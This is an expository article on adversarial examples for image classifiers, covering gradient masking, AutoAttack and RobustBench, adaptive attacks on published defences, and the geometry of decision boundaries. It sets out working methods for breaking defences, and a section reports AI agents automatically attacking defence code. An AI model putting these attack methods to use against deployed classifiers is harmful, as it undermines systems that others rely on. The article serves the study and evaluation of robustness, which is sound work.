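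The attacker can replace the step whose output jumps with a similar smooth function, but only when computing the gradient. The real network still runs forwards, so the loss stays exact. If the step only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can return its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Attacks that also used the substitute in the forward direction worked far worse or not at all.

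Buckman and colleagues had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% after adding adversarial training. With the substitute gradient, these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one.

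Text causes a similar difficulty even when the model has no defence. An attacker has to swap one whole token (a word or part of a word) for another, but the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it predicts the effect of a swap poorly.

Random gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on every run. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. An attacker can solve this by averaging the gradients over many draws, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss.

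The earlier CIFAR-10 picture, with a margin of 2 and 3,072 derivatives of 0.05 or −0.05, shows how much averaging can help. Suppose the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each derivative. A single draw then has the right sign for only 54% of the values, and a step of 8/255 lowers the average margin by about 0.4. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise to 0.05, which makes the sign right for 84% of the values. The same step then lowers the margin by about 3.3, more than enough to cross the boundary.

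Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. The strongest attack they tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

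Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying, for example to search for a cleaner version of the image. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes through the loop. Fifty passes shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if each derivative is 0.5, and enlarge it by a factor of more than 600 million if each is 1.5.

The attacker solves this with a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

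Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a digit. The defence replaces each input with a similar picture from the generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the actual defence finds its replacements by an imperfect search, and this altered the examples. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a substitute gradient and succeeded on 45% of the images, which is why they count Defense-GAN as only partly broken.

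### What the warning signs prove

Some defences mask gradients by accident. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- **One step beats many.** A many-step attack could always take the same single step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it is stuck or has badly chosen settings. This doesn't prove masking, since PGD can also get stuck on a smooth function, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.
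- **Black-box beats white-box.** An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them. If an attack without gradients does better, the white-box estimate of robust accuracy is too high, but the network may still be fairly robust.
- **An unlimited budget fails.** With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so a network with ten equally common classes can't be right more than about 10% of the time. Higher accuracy proves that the attack is failing. It doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist within the much smaller intended budget.
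- **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** Each success is an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed. If random sampling finds nothing, that proves little, because it rarely works even on undefended networks.
- **A larger budget doesn't help.** A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. A curve that stays flat over a wide range of budgets suggests a stuck attack, although a short flat stretch can be real.

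A network can be fairly robust even when a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones. Croce and Hein attacked nine MNIST networks with both kinds. The gradient-free attack was the strongest on eight of them, usually by one to six percentage points, but all eight still classified more than 80% of the images correctly under every attack combined.

The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of one method for detecting adversarial examples, but they then evaded the method every time.

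### Applying the signs to a defence from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way classified 88.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 90.7% for the same network with standard training. Under a 250-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 5% with standard training.

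The budget alone makes the 56% suspicious. Zou and colleagues used an l2 budget of 7, which is 14 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and enough to change every color value in an image by about 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The clearest warning sign comes from their transfer tests. The reward-trained network correctly classified 49% of the adversarial examples made by attacking it directly, but only 8% of those made on a network with standard training. The attack that never used the reward-trained network's gradients was therefore far more effective than the one that did. It also showed that the network's robust accuracy in this test was at most about 8%.

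A better gradient attack removed nearly all of the advantage. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, accuracy was 16.7% for the reward-trained network and 15.4% for the standard one. (These tests probably used a smaller budget than the PGD test, since the standard network did better in them, so only the comparison between the two networks is informative.)

Zou and colleagues agree that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. On the standard network, successive PGD gradients point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the cosine similarity falls to about −0.2, so steps tend to partly undo each other. The gradients are also shorter, but PGD's step length doesn't depend on gradient length, so the changes of direction probably matter more. Auto-PGD shrinks its steps when progress stalls, which may be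 why it performed better.

Zou and colleagues see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to go beyond standard PGD. Athalye and colleagues had argued that this should not count as robustness, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

Combining the reward-based method with adversarial training gave 32.4% accuracy at the end of the AutoAttack tests, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone, so part of the gain may be real. But the combined network still showed the warning sign. It correctly classified 47% of the examples made on itself and only 23% of those made on the network with adversarial training alone. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for reward-trained networks to future work.

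### AutoAttack and its gradient-free part

Many failed evaluations come from badly chosen attack settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
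3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) works by trial and error. The l∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel in a stripe randomly raised or lowered by ε. It then picks a random square in the image and raises or lowers each colour channel inside it by ε, keeping the change only if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size.

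Every change is as large as the budget allows, so flat stretches of the loss don't stop the search. On the staircase, moving t to 0.1 crosses the boundary in one step. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, are especially sensitive to them. The attack still needs scores that respond to its changes, because it uses those scores to select which changes to keep.

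The four attacks fail on different networks. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255, and the accuracy each defence's own paper reported.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, by Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
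| A network by Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result and Square Attack is weaker, as one would expect without gradient masking. On the network by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack almost completely fails, although two other attacks break every image. On k-winners-take-all, FAB finds no adversarial examples and Square Attack does best.

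Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that always give the same answer for the same input. Under this attack, accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The remaining network's reported accuracy was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's figure, but came from an attack that used much more computation. They also tested nine randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients per step, and found lower accuracy than reported for all nine.

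### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The organisers run the attack themselves with fixed perturbation budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the l∞ norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm.

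RobustBench excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop before producing an output. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of unusable gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since some randomised defences have proven guarantees.

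Developers can also end up tailoring their defences to a fixed test. RobustBench therefore flags results that may be unreliable, accepts attacks from outside researchers, and lists the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in an early version of the leaderboard, adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy only from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56%.

### Attacks designed for one defence

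An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them without new techniques. The inventors of almost all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but had often copied them from work on other defences without adjusting them enough.

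K-winners-take-all, the defence in the last row of the table, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off at once. Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Their gradient attacks used only 20 to 40 steps, and their black-box attacks relied on examples from separately trained networks.

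Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found that it changed in irregular jumps, even when the image changed by less than 0.1%. They therefore estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget, and followed that instead. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks, had left accuracy at 18.5% on a network with the same type of defence, so even a varied set of attacks can overestimate robustness considerably. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy than 0.16%, so here too the added defence had reduced robustness.

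Sometimes the attacker has to change the goal of the search. One of the 13 defences, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the noise shifts the scores too much towards another class. This catches PGD's adversarial examples because the network is unusually confident about them. It also catches minimum-norm examples, because they lie so close to the boundary that noise pushes them back across, and running either attack for longer doesn't help.

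Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the original image the same scores as that image. All the resulting examples fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. When the search also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

Another defence had a simpler weakness. It computed its scores from random samples, and the scores varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from cases like these that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

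### AI agents as attackers

Language models that write and run code offer a way to test that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples for 1,000 images per defence. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course that presents them in clean, simple code, and the other 51 were implementations from research projects. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its original level.

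The agents had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, try a single FGSM step, and then extend this to many steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, breaking 21%, although it broke 54% of the exercises.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then found a working single-step attack for 13 and a many-step attack for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

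Masked gradients stopped the agents too. One agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues found that when the gradient existed but didn't help the search, the agents never worked out how to fix it.

Results improved within months. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. Agents could already automate some of the work, but not every success required an attack tailored to the defence, because gradient-free search alone can break many defences. These figures are for 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

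## What attacks reveal about the shape of decision boundaries

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and a direction in which the boundary is near. Combining the results of many attacks reveals some of the boundary's shape, which helps explain why simple searches succeed.

### Worst-case and random directions

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an l2 distance r. Let n be the direction that leads straight to it, as a vector of length 1. Moving a distance t in some other direction v, also of length 1, brings the image closer to the boundary by only t(n·v). The image therefore reaches the boundary after a distance of

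t = r/(n·v)

The direct route has n·v = 1. For a random direction in d dimensions, the squares of v's d components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and n·v is typically about 1/√d. The distance to the boundary in a random direction is therefore about r√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, the same factor that separated an aligned step from a random one in the earlier worked example.

If an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary in d dimensions, half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it, and only about one in six reaches it within a distance of r√d. Much shorter noise almost never crosses the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation crosses it less than once in 50 million tries. A network can therefore classify noisy images reliably even if every one of them lies very close to a boundary.

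Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between random noise and an unrestricted attack, where the attacker can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The projection of n, the unit normal to the decision boundary, onto such a subspace has a length of about √(m/d). If the smallest unrestricted perturbation that reaches the boundary has length r, the smallest one within the subspace therefore has a length of about r√(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest unrestricted one.

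They proved that nearly the same rule holds for a curved boundary if it bends gently enough. For all but very small subspaces, this roughly requires that a ball of radius 5r(d/m) fit against each side of the boundary at every point. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the radius is 500r. The perturbation travels about 10r, mostly parallel to the boundary, and over that distance the boundary deviates from a flat one by at most about 0.1r.

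Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using a search similar to DeepFool and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input's dimensions. The average distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. The measured distances and the distances used to predict them both come from an attack, so both may be too long, but similar errors would partly cancel in the ratio.

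Another demonstration allowed only changes to the image made by combining copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. The space of these combinations had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, yet a combination too faint to see still changed the network's answer.

### Isolated points or whole regions

A neural network's scores change continuously with its input, so if the margin is negative at one point, it is also negative throughout a small ball around that point. Adversarial examples therefore can't literally be scattered like the rational numbers, which fill no interval, as Szegedy and colleagues guessed. It is still an open question how large the adversarial regions are and in how many directions they extend.

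In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted mutually perpendicular directions that lead to errors. Suppose a flat boundary with unit normal n lies at distance r from the input, and k mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε all lean equally towards it. The squares of their cosines with n add up to at most 1, so each perturbation moves the input at most ε/√k towards the boundary. They can all reach it if ε/√k is at least r, so at most about (ε/r)² directions are possible. If ε is twice r, that allows four directions, and if ε is ten times r, it allows 100.

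"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" searched for orthogonal directions in which a small perturbation of an image fools a network. On a fully connected MNIST network, with perturbations of l2 length up to 5, it found 44 such directions for the average image and more than 200 for the most vulnerable ones. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 built from these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, it found only about 15 directions that fooled the first, two of which also fooled the second.

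These counts depend heavily on the permitted length. By the formula, an image with 44 directions could lie 0.75 from a flat boundary, since (5/0.75)² is about 44. The counts show that adversarial examples form regions with many dimensions, but not that the boundary has a complicated shape.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report that the counts also have a technical flaw. Tramèr and colleagues built perpendicular perturbations and then clipped the pixels to their valid range, which changes the angles. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations remained exactly perpendicular. Perturbations at other angles can still span many dimensions, so the flaw casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the general finding.

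Attacks confined to a subspace give similar evidence. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that their success rate drops markedly only when the subspace has less than about 10% of the input's dimensions. The √(d/m) rule gives a factor of 3.2 at 10%, so this is roughly the result to expect if the attack budgets were about three times the usual distance to the boundary.

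Attacks tend to stop near decision boundaries. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, measured the strongest random noise under which 70% of an input's noisy copies keep its label. For large MNIST and ImageNet networks, adversarial examples tolerated significantly less noise than natural images. If the boundary is flat, this noise level per pixel value is about 1.9 times the input's distance to the boundary, so low tolerance is expected when an attack stops soon after crossing.

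### One perturbation for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single nearly invisible pattern to natural photographs changes a network's label for most of them, and that the same pattern often works on other networks. The 2017 conference poster of the same title lists success rates of 78% to 94%.

A universal perturbation would be impossible if the nearest boundary lay in an unrelated direction for each image. In 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/55, so a perturbation aimed at one image's boundary would have to be 55 times longer to reach another's. If the directions for many images instead have a cosine of 0.2 with one common direction, a perturbation along it only has to be 5 times as long as the distance to each image's nearest boundary. The poster reports that the directions perpendicular to the boundary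 near different images are highly correlated. One can find a universal perturbation by collecting the adversarial directions of a small sample of images and taking the direction they have most in common.

Correlation alone doesn't explain how one shift can fool a network on both of two classes separated by a single flat boundary, since a shift that moves one class towards the boundary moves the other away from it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) therefore adds curvature to the explanation. It reports that the boundary tends to curve towards the images along a shared set of directions. Where it does, moving either way along such a direction soon reaches the boundary. Networks also have more than two classes, and the poster notes that most perturbed images are assigned to a few dominant labels.

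### Fifty perpendicular directions

The most detailed measurements so far are those that Paiton and colleagues published in November 2026. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compared a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, after ordinary training and after adversarial training with an l2 budget of 0.5. For each image they proceeded as follows:

1. Search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
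2. Search for the smallest one perpendicular to all those found so far, and repeat until there are 50. The solver keeps every pixel valid during the search, so no clipping changes the angles.
3. Pick 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first few perturbations, and use binary search to find the boundary along each.

The search found all 50 directions for all 100 images. The perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction on the ordinarily trained network, but they became noticeable at about the twentieth on the adversarially trained one. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report imply that the search found the boundary within a given l2 distance for the following numbers of images out of 100.

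| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A better search could only raise the numbers for the first direction. For the ordinarily trained network, every image had a decision boundary within the usual l2 budget of 0.5 in each of the first ten directions.

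The fifty perpendicular directions mean that the boundary bends or has many separate stretches near the image, unless the search missed the nearest points by a wide margin. If the scores were linear, each of the nine wrong classes would have one flat boundary. Nine perpendicular directions would cover every route towards those boundaries, and any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to all of them. The directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted, however, all leaned towards the same stretch of boundary, so a single flat boundary could account for them.

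The boundary was also near in most of the directions between the 50 perturbations. Its distance grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, mostly over the first few. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. For some images, however, the boundary was much farther away between two of the 50 directions than along either one.

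These in-between distances are probably too low on average. Paiton and colleagues counted a random direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. For the ordinarily trained network, sometimes only 40% of directions did. Longer perturbations are more likely to leave that range, so the excluded directions probably had longer distances to the boundary than average.

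The results on MNIST were similar but less striking. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, perhaps because nearly every MNIST pixel is at one end of its range and can move only one way.

### Where the boundary bends

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has a curvature of zero. A decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions can bend by a different amount in each of 3,071 perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues calculated all these curvatures at points on the boundary near 50 of their images. They used networks with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at corners.

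On average, the boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images. It was also much more curved within the subspaces the attack found than within random ones. This fits the earlier results of Fawzi and colleagues, who used random subspaces and found that distances to the boundary were close to those for a flat one. The boundary can be almost flat in most directions and still bend considerably in the few that matter most to an attack.

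At every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinarily trained network, it bent away on average. The boundary could still bend towards the images in the shared directions, because an average over thousands of directions is little evidence about a small group of them.

Paiton and colleagues also question how earlier studies calculated curvature. They tested two older formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known exactly. One, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude, though they say it may have been right in its original use. The other, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, did much better than Paiton and colleagues suggest. Its errors are exactly those that one extra curvature of zero would cause, which hardly matters among thousands of directions.

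### Training matters more than architecture

Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther from the images, as the table shows, and flattened it both near adversarial examples and between test images. Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a WideResNet-70, a larger network with higher robust accuracy. The boundary was nearly the same distance from the images in both architectures after ordinary training. It was farther away in the larger network after adversarial training, but architecture still affected the distance much less than the training method did.

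The curvature results were also similar for the two architectures, although those for the larger network come from only ten images and eight directions per image. Each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single trained network. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random starting weights, and the results varied little.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. In the ResNet-50, the 50 directions led to a more even mixture of wrong classes for eight of the ten original classes. This held for only six classes in the larger network, so the effect may not be general.

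In an earlier comparison of MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly moved the boundary. The boundaries of two networks were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction when both had ordinary training, and 0.63 apart when one had adversarial training. The ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 from the image, so a perturbation of length 5 crossed both. Adversarial training at the time usually meant training on FGSM examples, which can mask gradients without moving the boundary much. This probably explains why the result differs from later ones.

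The same study found that the decision boundaries of even quite different kinds of model lie close together. For a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap between two models' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. This held in adversarial directions, in random directions and in the direction of the nearest image of another class.

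### Measuring the size of the boundary

Researchers can also use attacks to estimate the area of the decision boundary within a region. A folded boundary has more area than a smooth one, but nobody can compute that area directly in thousands of dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, instead measure the volume of a thin layer containing every point within a small distance ε of the boundary. This volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area.

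To estimate the volume of the layer of points near a decision boundary, researchers picked 100,000 random points in a region and attacked each with one FGSM step. The steps were between 0.0003 and 0.003 of the pixel range, short enough for the network to be nearly linear along them. The share of points whose label changed approximates the share of the region that the layer fills. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound.

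Researchers trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. For convolutional networks, the amount of decision boundary around the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary in the areas between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no such regular pattern.

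This result links a smaller boundary near the data to better accuracy on ordinary images, but Burfitt and colleagues did not test whether a smaller boundary also goes with robustness. The measure can't distinguish a boundary that is closer to the images from one that is more folded, since both have more area near the data. It also relies on an l∞ attack measuring every network's boundary on the same scale. The ratio between l2 and l∞ distances depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels, so a training method that changes this spread could change the estimate without changing the boundary's area.

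### Why a rough gradient is enough

If the boundary is close and fairly flat, an attack needs only a roughly correct direction. If r is the shortest distance to a flat boundary, moving at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches it after a distance of r/cos θ. An error of 60° therefore doubles the distance, and an error of 80° multiplies it by less than six. For 98 of the 100 images in the table, the ordinarily trained network's boundary was within 0.25, half the usual l2 budget. If the boundary were flat, a gradient that was wrong by up to 60° would still lead to an adversarial example within the budget for each of those 98 images.

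Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, exploited this to attack networks that reveal only their top label, so that the attacker has no gradient to compute. Their attack, qFool, works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the image until the label changes, then use binary search to find a point on the boundary.
2. Try many small random changes around that point. Add together the ones that change the label, subtract the ones that don't, and use the result as an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
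3. Return to the original image and search for the boundary along that direction.

The direction comes from a part of the boundary away from the nearest point, but if the boundary is nearly flat, its orientation is almost the same in both places. The attack then repeats the process from the new, closer boundary point.

A poor estimate of the direction can still help a lot. On a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, 300 random changes give a direction with a cosine of about 0.24 to the correct one. Moving in that direction reaches the boundary after about 4r, where r is the shortest distance to it, compared with about 55r for a typical random direction. Liu and colleagues used the attack to fool Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with a small number of queries.

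A targeted attack has to start from a picture of the target class, because random noise almost never produces one particular wrong label. That picture may be far from the original. Liu and colleagues' targeted attack moves along the boundary in short steps and estimates its direction again after each one, rather than treating the boundary as flat over the whole distance.

### What the measurements can miss

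Most of these measurements depend on gradients, so they can mislead by describing only the parts of the boundary that gradients lead to. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a search for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial directions around each of 500 ImageNet pictures. For an ordinary network, the search found more than 50 directions for 30% of the pictures. For an adversarially trained version at larger budgets, it found none for about 80% of the pictures and at least 90 for most of the rest. The paper attributes the missing directions to gradient masking.

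Gradients can also fail far from the data. Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training, many points there had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. This made FGSM much less effective, and they advise using a different attack in such regions.

Two-dimensional pictures of the boundary can also mislead. A flat slice through the input space shows true distances, unlike a projection, which can put distant points on top of one another. But a random slice through a CIFAR-10 image is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. By the √(d/m) rule, the nearest boundary point in the slice is about 39 times as far away as the nearest one in the full input space.

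A slice that contains the direct route to the boundary shows the right distance but can make the boundary look too flat. Fawzi and colleagues supported their assumption of low curvature with slices that combined the direct route with one random direction, but they acknowledged that the curvature in these slices isn't the curvature their theorem requires. Later measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that a random direction will usually miss the strongest bends, which lie in the directions an attack would find.

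## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

A standard network's decision boundary passes close to almost every image. One proposed explanation is that any classifier's would, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every point in a region lies near its edge. Theorems prove this for inputs spread evenly over such a space. Whether it explains the failures of image classifiers depends on how photographs are spread through that space.

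### The argument from concentration of measure

If we split all possible images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 into a brighter half and a darker half, a perturbation of l2 length 0.74 can move 99% of them across the dividing line, even though two random images are typically about 23 apart. Bright and dark values mostly cancel in a random image, so average brightness varies little from image to image, and a small change to every value is usually enough to move an image into the other half.

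Other ways of halving the space do little better. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: whenever a set holds at least half of the probability, almost everything else lies within a short distance of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn it into an argument about classifiers:

1. The inputs of each class are spread over the unit cube, the set of all valid images, without too much crowding.
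2. The classifier gives every point of the cube a label. At most one class can have a region that fills more than half of the cube, so pick a class c whose region doesn't.
3. The points with other labels then fill at least half of the cube. By concentration, nearly every point lies within a short distance ε of them.
4. Only a sliver of class c's region is therefore safe, meaning more than ε away from any other label.
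5. Unless the inputs of class c crowd into that sliver, the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong or has an adversarial example within ε of them.

Nothing here depends on the network's architecture or training. In the l2 norm, the share of class c's inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − U_c · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This form includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found a misprint in the published exponent. The fraction is the largest volume the safe points can have, and U_c is the highest density of class c relative to an even spread. The probability that a point drawn from class c is safe can be at most the product of the two.

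If the class is spread evenly, U_c is 1, and at the usual l2 budget of 0.5 the bound guarantees that at least 85% of its inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. But if the class uses only 90% of the range of each of the 3,072 values, its volume is 0.9^3072, so the density term U_c is a number with 141 digits. The bound is then below zero, and guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 10, twenty times the usual budget.

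The bound is also weak for l∞ attacks. If images are evenly spread and a classifier checks whether a single input value is above 0.5, an l∞ budget of 8/255 can change the answer for only about 6% of images. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and show that it isn't just a fault of their proof.

The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because it also counts perturbations that change the true label. In those cases the classes are close together, and the classifier has made no mistake.

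### Two spheres and a network with no measured errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the correct answer is always known. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which one. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

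They then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returned to the original sphere after every step, so the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples were possible data points, which contradicts the idea that such examples must lie away from the data.

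Errors can be this rare and this close because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction we call north. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 0.045. A polar cap covering 1% of the surface therefore starts at a height of 0.10, and a typical point is about 0.10 away from it. In three dimensions, a 1% cap would start at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator would be about 1.3 away.

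A cap is the best case, since any other set of errors with the same area is at least as close to the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to prove that, for an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. Improving the distance is extremely demanding. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances they found were close to this limit.

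Adversarial examples can still be avoided in this problem, because the limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the problem has perfect solutions. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares the outputs of its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, the ellipsoid ended up entirely between the two spheres, so the network had no adversarial examples.

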